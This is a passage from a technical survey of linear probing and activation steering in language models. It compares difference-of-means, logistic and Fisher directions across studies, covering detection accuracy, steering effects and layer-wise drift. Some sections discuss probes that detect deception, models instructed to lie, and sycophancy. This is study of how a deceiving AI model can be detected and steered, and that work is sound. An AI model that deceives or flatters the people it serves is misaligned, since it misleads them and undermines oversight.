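### Hundreds of examples in thousands of dimensions

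A fitted probe can also detect worse than the difference of means even when the data do not change between training and testing, if it has too few examples to learn how the activations vary. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 500 activations contain only about 2 million numbers. Once the class means are subtracted, those activations do not vary in at least 3,598 independent directions. The difference of means does not use the covariance and needs only 4,096 estimates, one for each dimension.

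Suppose the activations in the earlier example with diagonal noise have 998 further coordinates that contain only independent noise with variance 1. The table gives the approximate AUROC on new examples from the same distribution. Shrinkage here means adding a constant γ to the estimated variance in every direction. The last column uses the best γ for each sample size.

| Training examples | Difference of means | Fisher, no shrinkage | Fisher, best shrinkage |
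|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.69 | no inverse exists | 0.70 |
| 1,250 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Without shrinkage, the Fisher direction needs slightly more than two examples per dimension to detect as well as the difference of means. With 1,250 examples, shrinkage with a γ of about 3.4 takes it from much worse than the difference of means to modestly better. Shrinkage helps because it limits the weight on directions whose variance only looks low because the sample is small, while still reducing the weight on the one direction whose variance really is high. With 500 examples, shrinkage can improve little on the difference of means.

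Tuning the penalty has a similar effect on logistic regression. RAPTOR, the method of Gao and colleagues, tries several penalty strengths, keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and refits the probe. They compared it with a fixed-penalty probe and a difference-of-means probe on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives each method's test accuracy (in %), averaged over the models, at the layer that did best in validation.

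| Dataset | Difference of means | Logistic, fixed penalty | Logistic, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSA (sentiment) | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Cities | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Common | 69.9 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| CounterFact | 79.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 70.0 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| Sarcasm | 86.7 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| All six | 82.7 | 83.6 | 86.6 |

On Common, the difference of means beat the fixed-penalty probe in all six models, and the tuned probe beat both. Much of the variation between datasets comes from a badly chosen penalty, so comparing only the first two columns would make the choice of objective seem to depend more on the dataset than it does. Tuned logistic regression beat the difference of means by 4.0 points at the best layer and by 7.2 points on average over layers, so the difference of means also depends more on a good choice of layer.

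These figures may overstate the difference between the directions, because accuracy also depends on the threshold, and the difference-of-means probe used a simple midpoint as its threshold. All the test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples.

### When to expect each objective to win

A tuned logistic probe is the better default for held-out data from the same source. It can cancel high-variance features that the difference of means cannot, and its penalty limits overfitting when examples are scarce. With only a few hundred examples, the difference of means can beat a logistic or Fisher probe that has not been tuned this way.

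On new data, the difference of means does better when the training pairs are closely matched, the examples are few, and the fitted probe has probably relied on low-variance features that predict the label only in the training data. The last-token deception results fit these conditions. Logistic regression does better when the training and new data share the same large sources of variation, which may be why it did better across kinds of truth.

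The evidence conflicts on whether the gap between difference-of-means and logistic probes narrows in larger models. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means classified worse than logistic regression in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model but about equally well in larger ones. Gao and colleagues found that tuned logistic regression led by 4.4 points in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models. On Cities alone, the lead shrank from 1.6 points in the smaller model to 0.6 in the larger, partly because both probes were close to 100%. The difference of means may therefore catch up in larger models only on simple factual statements.

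The results on Roleplaying are also hard to interpret. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe scored 0.706, while a logistic probe from Apollo Research with a similar training design scored 0.964 on Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the gap is due to the larger model, but they did not compare the two objectives on that model, so the ranking could differ at that size.

The data used for tuning may matter as much as the objective. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty on validation examples from the training dataset, where a probe that relies on a shortcut still scores well. Ying and colleagues choose theirs by AUROC on other kinds of truth, where a probe scores worse if its shortcut works for only one kind. A developer who expects new topics can likewise hold out whole topics from training to set the penalty, and reserve others for the final test.

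## Which direction changes the model's behaviour?

A direction can separate two classes perfectly even if the model never uses it. Training a probe finds a direction along which the activations differ when the property is present, but it doesn't take into account how later layers use those activations to produce the output. To test whether a direction matters to the model, researchers change the activations along it while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

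Suppose the later layers respond to an activation h through a linear readout β·h. Adding αv to the activation changes the readout by α(β·v). If v is perpendicular to β, the output stays the same, even if v separates the classes well.

The size of the step matters too. Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, which closes the gap between the two classes' average scores, the step for a probe with weights w and a difference of means δ is

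step = (w·δ / w·w) w

This step is the projection of δ onto w, so its length is the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier (300, 3) example, the Fisher direction is (0.03, 3) and the step along it is (0.06, 6). The table gives the change in each coordinate as a share of the gap between the class means.

| Coordinate that the model reads | Difference-of-means step, (300, 3) | Fisher step, (0.06, 6) |
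|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.02% |
| Second | 100% | 200% |

Both steps look equally large to their own probes. If the model reads the first coordinate, however, the Fisher step does almost nothing.

### Turning false statements true in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark used such steps to compare the objectives in LLaMA-2. They gave the model a few statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement to label. They added a probe's step to the activations in a group of layers at the end of the new statement and its punctuation. Most of the probes were trained on other topics, such as cities.

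They scored the model's answer as P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over statements, and reported the normalised indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = (score of steered false statements − score of false statements) / (score of true statements − score of false statements)

If false statements score −0.6, true ones 0.4, and steered false ones 0.1, the NIE is 0.7. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled steered false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The reverse test subtracts the step from true statements and swaps the two classes in the formula.

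The table gives the false-to-true effects.

| Training statements | 13B, logistic | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

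The difference of means had a large advantage in the 13-billion-parameter model and usually a small one in the 70-billion-parameter model. It had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, counting both directions of change and leaving out the last row. Both exceptions were true-to-false tests in the larger model. In one, with probes trained on cities, the logistic effect was 0.99 and the difference-of-means effect was 0.89.

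The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. Step length might explain part of it. If the logistic direction has a low cosine with the difference of means, its step is also much shorter, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a worse direction from that of a shorter step.

A high NIE shows that the model's answer depends on a direction, but it doesn't identify the concept that the direction represents. The probes in the last row were trained on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, and they were generally poor at telling true statements from false ones. Their difference-of-means direction still had an NIE of 0.70 in the smaller model. For the Spanish statements, truth has a 0.95 correlation with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so the step may have moved the model's representation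 of the statements towards plausible text instead of towards truth.

Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) replicated one of these interventions in *MURANO*, using their open-source toolkit for interpretability experiments and the difference of means from cities and their negations in the 13B model. Their NIE was 0.88 for false to true and 0.98 for true to false, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. They did not repeat the logistic intervention, so they confirmed the size of the difference-of-means effect but not its advantage over the logistic one.

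The advantage has a precedent in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which steered the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to make a model more truthful. It compared the logistic weights with the difference of means, and according to Bajwa and Poesio, the difference of means worked clearly better.

### The worst-case argument for the difference of means

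Belrose's post for EleutherAI gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the model has a linear readout β·x + α for its own version of the concept, and we don't know β. That version may differ from ours, and our labels may contain mistakes. The argument assumes only that the readout is a useful predictor of our labels, in the earlier sense that it beats the best constant score.

If we knew β, the most effective step of a given length would point along β. Since we don't, Belrose looks for the unit vector u whose worst result over all permitted readouts is best. Split β into a part along the difference of means δ and a part perpendicular to it:

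β = bδ + β⊥

u·β = b(u·δ) + u·β⊥

The theorem about useful predictors implies that b is positive, but β⊥ can point in any direction perpendicular to δ. If u has a component perpendicular to δ, some permitted readout has a β⊥ that opposes this component strongly enough to make u·β negative. Steering along u would then push that readout the wrong way. The second term vanishes for every readout only when u points along δ.

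In the earlier example with diagonal noise, the difference of means is (2, 0) and the Fisher direction is (1.1, −0.9). A readout with weights (1, 2), suitably scaled, meets the assumption. Adding the difference of means raises the readout's output by 2, but adding the Fisher direction changes it by 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, because b can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also covers readouts that a capable model may be unlikely to have, such as (1, 2), which has an AUROC of only 0.58 in this example. If the model's readout were instead the Fisher direction, a step of length one along that direction would change the readout by 1.42, compared with 1.1 for a step of the same length along the difference of means.

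The guarantee is also not specific to the concept being probed, because it applies to every linear readout that predicts the labels, including readouts of confounders. If true statements are also more probable as text in the training data, a readout of text probability predicts the labels, so the same step raises it too. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear readouts, errors in estimating the class means from a small sample, or whether the model will still write fluent text.

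Other arguments for the difference of means assume more about the data. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyses an idealised case where the two activations in every contrastive pair differ by the same vector. The average difference then equals that vector, while a classifier trained with cross-entropy only approximates its direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves that rescaling features or rotating the noise can turn the weights of ridge, logistic and support vector probes away from the concept's direction.

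Some researchers use one objective to predict behaviour and another to steer it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trains a logistic probe to predict whether a model will call an external tool, then steers that decision with a difference of means. Herbster and colleagues steer with logistic directions, partly because they can use the fitted threshold to decide which tokens need an intervention. Their two directions were nearly the same in three of four cases, so the choice probably matters little for steering in those cases.

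### Averaging logistic probes over conflicts

Logistic directions can also steer well, depending on how researchers build them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system instruction when the user contradicted it, which the model rarely does without steering. The test covered four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each demand appeared in the system prompt half the time, and each setting produced 768 replies.

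Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent, and a program that checks formatting may still count the reply as compliant. One setting appeared to raise compliance to 0.276, but 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. The paper therefore measures compliance only among replies that pass a quality check.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Share of sound replies that follow the system |
|---|---|
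| None | 0.132 |
| One conflict's logistic probe, step of 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, step of 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, step of 7 | 0.530 |
| Fisher | 0.156 |

The Fisher direction separated the outcomes best on these four conflicts but barely raised compliance, and it introduced refusals and repetition. Averaging the probes may help because each contains a part specific to its own conflict, and those parts partly cancel. A single logistic probe trained on all four conflicts also steered less well than the average probe, although the two directions had high cosine similarity. The paper's explanation is that the conflicts with the largest differences in activations dominate the pooled probe.

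This is evidence that the training objective alone doesn't determine how well a direction steers. The experiment didn't test steering with a plain difference of means, so it doesn't show that logistic probes steer better than that method.

The average direction may also do something other than make the model obey the system. At the best setting, compliance exceeded 0.65 in six of the eight arrangements of demands. It reached 0.85 when the system asked for plain text and the user for JSON, but stayed near zero when the roles were reversed. For that conflict, the direction may just make plain text more likely. That wouldn't explain the results for lists or greetings, where steering succeeded in both arrangements. The checker also counted replies in the future tense as present tense, so some successes in the tense conflict were spurious.

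### Probes that decode but do nothing

The Fisher direction in that experiment was computed with almost no regularisation, which may be why it steered so poorly. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation directly by intervening along their birth-year probes in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model the prompt "[name] was born in 19" and used its probabilities for the next digit to determine the decade it predicted.

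Suppose one person was born in the 1920s and another in the 1980s. Their intervention replaces the component of the first person's layer 8 activation along the probe direction with the second person's. If the model uses this direction for birth years, its prediction should move towards the 1980s. The error is the squared distance between the new prediction and the second person's actual decade.

For comparison, they used a method called Distributed Alignment Search to train a direction to make this intervention work. They ran a similar test on a four-layer toy transformer that another group had trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, the ideal model must track the probability of each hidden state, so the correct output after an intervention is known exactly. The angles in the table are measured from the direction trained for causal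 effect or, in the toy model, from the corresponding plane.

| Measure | Unregularised probe | Ridge probe with the best penalty | Trained for causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years, error after intervention | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Birth years, angle | 84.7° | 26.3° | 0° |
| Toy model, error after intervention | 0.214 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| Toy model, angle | 89.8° | 28.9° | 0° |

For birth years, an error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. This happens because, as the ridge weight formula shows, low-variance components that barely correlate with the target get large weights when there is no penalty. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues also searched combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights in the unregularised birth-year probe and found no direction that changed the model's prediction.

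Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. On held-out sequences from the toy process, the unregularised probe's squared error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet intervening along its directions still did almost nothing. Low-variance components can carry real, stable information that the model doesn't use.

The birth-year test only makes changes as large as the natural differences between people. Two people typically differ by about 0.2 along the unregularised direction and 2.8 along the ridge direction. The results therefore show that ordinary variation along the unregularised direction has no effect. A much larger change along it might still have one.

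Increasing the regularisation penalty helped only up to a point. The birth-year direction moved closer to the causally trained one and then away from it, while the intervention error fell and then rose. With two classes, an unlimited ridge penalty would give the difference of means. If the same pattern holds for two classes, a moderate correction for variance could steer better than the plain difference of means.

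That remains a conjecture for the probes most researchers use, because these experiments tested regression on continuous targets, not logistic classification. The experimenters also chose the penalty by its causal effect. Gao and colleagues instead steer with logistic weights whose penalty they chose by validation accuracy, and that penalty may not be the best one for steering.

### Perfect detection without control

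The difference of means can also fail. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A logistic probe and the difference of means both separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the difference of means, which points from real towards invented, made it refuse even less often.

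This doesn't contradict Belrose's theorem, whose assumption probably fails here. Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction from the model's output weights by subtracting the average for words that typically open an answer from the average for words that typically open a refusal. Its cosine with the difference of means was −0.06. A readout whose inner product with the difference of means is negative cannot be a useful predictor of whether the subject is invented, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

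The labels also matter, because the difference of means compared questions about invented subjects with questions about real ones, not refusals with made-up answers. The resulting direction could represent that Norlandia is unfamiliar to the model, or just a difference in how the questions look, without representing whether the model will refuse. Comparing refusals with made-up answers would have been a fairer test of difference of means for steering, but the study took its refusal direction only from the output weights.

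For another behaviour, a single direction worked for both detection and steering. Gemma normally wraps JSON in Markdown code-block markers. Subtracting the output weights for the code marker from those for an opening brace gave a direction that detected the wrapping, and adding this direction removed the wrapping from every reply. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so. But the difference of means for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to this direction. Galeone and colleagues conclude that a low cosine between a detecting and a steering direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

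They also reduced the made-up answers with a detection direction that was built from output weights and rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one false alarm among 55 questions about real things. It isn't clear that the rotation was responsible. In a preliminary test on 20 invented subjects, the unrotated direction already led to refusals on 85% of questions and the rotated one on 90%, a difference of one question.

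### Which parts of a direction have an effect?

A direction can influence the model even if most of the features it aligns with do not. Tiwari and colleagues examined a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. The direction came from a regression that separates truth from whether a statement is negated. Removing it from the activations flipped the model's True or False answer on 18% of statements, so the direction as a whole had a causal effect.

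The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the answer. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. They then removed equal-sized sets of features and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features removed, 16 in each set | Answers flipped |
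|---|---|
| On both lists | 13% |
| Aligned with the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing 54 features that were on both lists flipped 27% of answers. The model still answered True or False every time, so the flips were not caused by broken output. They didn't make the model more honest, since nearly all went from True to False and accuracy fell from 40% to 33% in the run that recorded it.

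Alignment is a poor guide partly because it doesn't measure how active a feature is. Removing a feature that points along the probe direction changes little if the feature rarely fires. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. They left logistic probes out of this analysis because the features with the largest weights depended so much on the penalty.

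### Judgements and generated text

Most of these experiments measure the effect on a single word or digit, whereas developers usually want to change what a model writes. Bajwa and Poesio measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the first measure, they steered the model as it read a transcript and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the behaviour was present, which gives an NIE like Marks and Tegmark's. For the second, they steered the model as it wrote a reply, and another model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply showed the behaviour. The table gives the results at twice the standard step, on data unlike the training data.

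| Test set | NIE, difference of means | NIE, logistic | Rating without steering | Rating, difference of means | Rating, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying (deception) | 0.35 | 0.04 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic-HH (high stakes) | 1.34 | 0.32 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The difference of means changed the model's judgements far more than the logistic direction did. Neither changed the replies much, except on held-out high-stakes prompts, which resembled the training data. On those prompts, the difference of means raised the replies' rating from 4.1 to 7.5, and the logistic direction raised it to about 5.3.

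The advantage of the difference of means may be overstated. Bajwa and Poesio used that method to choose which layers to steer, and they scaled the steps as Marks and Tegmark did, which makes the logistic step shorter. Each rating is also an average over only 24 replies.

For sycophancy, the best direction by the YES/NO measure came from a logistic probe that learned which tokens to weight. The other two directions came from averages over the whole reply, which probably diluted the signal in the final answer. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with last-token directions, so the result may be due more to the choice of tokens than to the objective.

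The two measures could move in opposite directions. On arithmetic questions, one standard step along the difference of means raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.4, but the NIE was −0.92, meaning the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. The coherence rating was only 4.2 at that strength, and at twice the step it fell to 1, the minimum.

### When one direction doesn't fit every input

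All the directions so far are the same for every input. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead built one for each question, using activations from the model's own written reasoning. They inserted these activations one at a time into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and noted which ones led to the correct answer. The direction for a question was the mean of the successful activations minus half the mean of the failed ones. Before the model answered, they rotated its last activation to point along this direction, without changing its length.

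Across 25 reasoning tasks, this raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, leaving accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. Averaging helped with instruction conflicts, presumably because the probes shared a useful component, but in the reasoning tasks the useful component seems to differ from question to question.

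Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to decide which activations counted as successful, so a question's direction may encode little more than its answer, instead of a way of solving it. The mean of the successful activations, with nothing subtracted, already gave 80% accuracy in Llama and 82% in Qwen.

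## How does the direction change from one layer to the next?

Researchers often find a direction at one layer and use it at another, or compare directions from different layers. Whether this makes sense depends on what stays the same between the layers. Accuracy is stable if a new probe, fitted at each layer, always separates the classes well. The direction is stable if those probes have high cosine similarity with one another. The direction transfers if, once found at one layer, it still detects the concept or steers the model at another.

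Probes trained separately at each layer can stay accurate even if the direction changes between layers and a probe from one layer fails at another. For example, if truth shifts only the first coordinate of the activations at layer 5 and only the second at layer 20, a new probe can be perfect at each layer. But the two directions are perpendicular, and the one from layer 5 can't detect truth at layer 20.

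Something similar happens in real models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted logistic probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On statements about which country a city is in, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but the early-layer probes pointed in different directions and only the later ones largely agreed. Training can also change the direction while leaving the classes just as easy to separate. When Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, the AUROC for telling reasoning problems from factual questions was still 1.00, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.45 for both the difference of means and the logistic probe.

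### The difference of means adds up across layers

Cosines between layers are meaningful because every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream. For a single example,

h at the next layer = h + f

where f is the layer's output. Averaging this equation over each class and subtracting gives

δ at the next layer = δ + (mean of f in the positive class − mean of f in the negative class)

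The new difference of means is therefore exactly the old one plus the difference of means of the layer's output. This holds for any distribution of activations and however f depends on h. It requires only that the means at both layers be taken over raw activations from the same examples and token position. The equality fails if each layer is standardised separately or if the directions are scaled to length one before they are added.

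Suppose every layer adds a class difference that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones and half as long as their sum. The sum then grows by a factor of √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.118, at each layer. Its cosine with the starting direction is 1/1.118 = 0.89 after one layer and 1/1.118¹⁵ = 0.19 after fifteen. If each addition is instead half as long as the original vector, each one turns the sum less than the one before.

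| Layers later | Additions half as long as the current vector | Additions half as long as the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

No layer removes the original class difference in either case. It is just as large after fifteen layers, though it is now a small part of a longer vector. The starting direction may therefore still detect well despite the low cosine. If the classes were three standard deviations apart along that direction, its AUROC was 0.98 (for Gaussian noise), and the AUROC changes only if later layers add noise along the same direction. Doubling the standard deviation would lower it to 0.86.

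If later layers only add class differences perpendicular to the original one, the cosine can get close to zero but never below it. A negative cosine means that later layers have added a class difference pointing against the original one.

### Trained probes also depend on the noise

The Fisher direction doesn't add up in this way because the within-class covariance changes too:

Σ at the next layer = Σ + K + Kᵀ + Σ_f

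Here Σ_f is the within-class covariance of the layer's output, and K is the covariance between h and f. The Fisher direction uses the inverse of this sum, and that inverse doesn't split into one term for h and another for f.

A probe's direction can change from one layer to the next even when the layer adds nothing that distinguishes the classes. Suppose the difference of means is (2, 0) and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, so the difference of means and the Fisher direction both point along the first coordinate. If the next layer adds the diagonal noise from the earlier worked example, the difference of means stays the same, but the Fisher direction turns by 39 degrees.

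A layer can also change the difference of means a lot while barely changing the Fisher direction. Suppose the layer instead adds a class difference of 6 on the second coordinate, along with enough noise to raise that coordinate's variance to 400. The difference of means becomes (2, 6), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the old one, and the Fisher direction becomes (2, 0.015).

Logistic and hinge probes have this problem even when they don't match the Fisher direction. They depend most on the examples near the boundary, which may be different at the next layer. If the samples differ between layers, unstable logistic weights lower the cosine further.

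### Measured cosines between layers

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tracked the directions of mathematical concepts through the layers of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each direction was the mean activation on texts about one concept minus the average over all concepts. Directions at neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity faded over 10 or 11 layers. In a test on held-out concepts, directions four layers apart had cosines of 0.58 to 0.79. These results are compatible with both patterns of growth in the table, which would give 0.64 and 0.71 at that distance.

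Gangloff also built 20 "pseudo-concepts" from randomly chosen texts, and their directions drifted at the same rate. This happens because the addition rule applies to any two groups of examples, so an accidental difference between random groups carries over from layer to layer just as a real one does. A cosine of 0.9 between neighbouring layers is therefore not evidence that the model maintains a concept.

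The concepts shared much of the drift. A single rotation, fitted on three quarters of them, predicted how the others would change between neighbouring layers with a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98. The pattern of similarities between concepts also hardly changed over most of the network, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. The choice of layer therefore matters much less when comparing two concepts at the same layer than when comparing one concept across layers.

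*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) found much more rotation in a larger set of models. Henry computed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 base models and divided each model's layers into regions around the peaks in class separation. The absolute cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of a region averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 for 91.5% of concept-model pairs. Sampling error explains little of this drop, because directions estimated from separate halves of the data at the peak layer had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the models, although directions at the first layer of a region are probably noisier.

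The two results are closer than they look. Henry measures rotation per layer as one minus the absolute cosine between the directions in neighbouring layers. It averaged 0.586 in GPT-2 but only 0.118 in Gemma-2-9B, a much deeper model. The Gemma figure corresponds to an average absolute cosine of 0.88, close to Gangloff's. Shallow models have fewer layers to build a representation, so each layer changes the direction more. Henry's average also depends on where his method sets the boundaries, because directions have less room to turn in a narrow region. Because he uses absolute cosines, a complete reversal would count as no rotation.

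Poulis and colleagues compared logistic probes from every pair of layers. On simple factual statements, the probes changed sharply in the middle layers and then became more alike. Probes for arithmetic and for counting cities converged less. None of these three studies compares how fast the direction turns under each objective. Hinge directions would probably change in much the same way as logistic ones, since Yao and colleagues found the two nearly identical at each layer.

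### Vectors that still steer at other layers

A steering vector from one layer often works at other layers, even when the directions found at those layers differ. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), steering vectors from layers farther apart had lower cosine similarity, but the vector from layer 13 still had an effect at earlier and later layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for a sparse-autoencoder feature from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. The most similar features at other layers were less similar the farther they were from layer 28, but adding the original feature's vector at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28.

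This is possible because a vector added to the residual stream at layer 20 is still present at layer 28 unless the layers in between cancel it, so it can reach the same later computation. Adding a vector after the layer it came from is a harder test, because it works only if the remaining layers still respond to it. In Shi's test, a logistic direction from layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B significantly changed moral judgements when added at any layer from 6 to 15, even though the two classes were much less clearly separated at layer 15 than at layer 10.

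Steering vectors from different layers can also have similar effects on the final layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured how each one changed the final layer's activations. The changes from all the vectors except the last layer's had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The change from the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest, perhaps because no later layers remained to process it.

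### Longer activations and very large coordinates

Activations usually get longer with depth because each layer adds to the running vector, and longer activations weaken the penalty on a trained probe. If activations are five times longer at layer 25 than at layer 5, the same C gives a penalty 25 times weaker. A logistic probe may therefore move away from the difference of means with depth for reasons unrelated to the concept. Poulis and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight decay and number of steps at every layer, so the weaker penalty may account for some of the change they saw.

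Longer activations also make a steering step of fixed length relatively smaller. Shi measures the step as a share of the typical activation length. In the 4-bit version of Qwen, steps of 40 to 60 were only 9 to 14% of that length, while a step of 2 in Llama had the same relative size. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead scales each step by the standard deviation of the activations along the direction. This accounts for the fact that a step of a given length is more unusual in a direction along which activations vary little.

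A few coordinates can also be much larger than the rest. If one coordinate averages 1,000 in the positive class and 997 in the negative class, it contributes 3 to the difference of means, despite a relative difference of only 0.3%. Suppose the remaining coordinates of the difference of means form a vector of length 1. This large coordinate can then distort cosines in either direction:

| Remaining coordinates at the two layers | Large coordinate at the two layers | Cosine without it | Cosine with it |
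|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Identical | 0 and 3 | 1 | 0.32 |

Recomputing the cosine without the few largest coordinates shows whether they determine the result. Standardising would also reduce their influence, but it changes the direction being compared.

A component that all activations share can similarly affect the cosines between raw activations. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), two random middle-layer activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if they came from the same modality and 0.65 if one came from text and the other from an image. Steering directions for the same concept in text and images had cosines between 0.14 and 0.60 for five concepts and around zero for three. Subtracting one class mean from the other removes whatever the classes share, so a high cosine between activations is little evidence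 of a high cosine between directions.

### Negated statements and instructions to lie

The angle between the directions for two datasets can also change with depth. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements about cities and for their negations. In early layers, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers and align in still later ones.

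This looks like a rotation, but the "close association" feature discussed earlier could produce it without any single feature changing direction. If the difference of means is t + a for ordinary statements and t − a for negated ones, where t represents truth and a is the association feature, perpendicular to t, the cosine between the two datasets' directions is

(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²)

If a keeps a length of 1 while the length of t, the truth feature, grows from 0.2 to 1 to 3, the cosine rises from −0.92 to 0 to 0.80. Later layers could produce this rise just by adding more of the truth feature.

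Poulis and colleagues found the same sequence with logistic probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on ordinary city statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that reverses under negation and along one that doesn't. The first direction's share fell from about 0.38 at layer 7 to about 0.33 at layer 12, while the second's rose from about 0.10 to about 0.33. By layer 16 the second direction had the larger share. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had earlier analysed layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this describes a transitional stage rather than the whole model.

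An instruction to lie, by contrast, makes the directions diverge across layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the difference of means between true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for false answers. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite in the final layers. Within each condition, classifiers still separated true from false statements accurately.

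One simple explanation uses the same algebra. Both conditions start with a similar representation of truth, t. Later layers also have to represent the upcoming answer, which for a true statement is "True" in the honest condition and "False" in the lying one. If r is the class difference due to the answer, the two directions are t + r and t − r. As r grows, the cosine between them falls from 1 towards −1, even if t doesn't change.

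Yang and colleagues measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second. The average drop was 1.45 for lying, 1.40 for a spatial task that required taking another person's perspective, and 1.16 for agreeing with a user's false opinion. But shuffling the truth labels often produced drops at least as large as the one for agreement (p = 0.63). Questions that the model reliably got wrong were meant to be a negative control, but their drop, though smaller at 0.88, was statistically significant. Taking the largest of many differences makes noisy directions appear to rotate, so the evidence is stronger for lying and perspective-taking than for agreement.

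### How context changes truth directions

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how background text changes truth directions in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model to support or refute a claim, with and without a relevant passage, and labelled each answer true or false. For each claim, they subtracted the activation before the false answer from the one before the true answer. They then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without the passage, and averaged it over claims.

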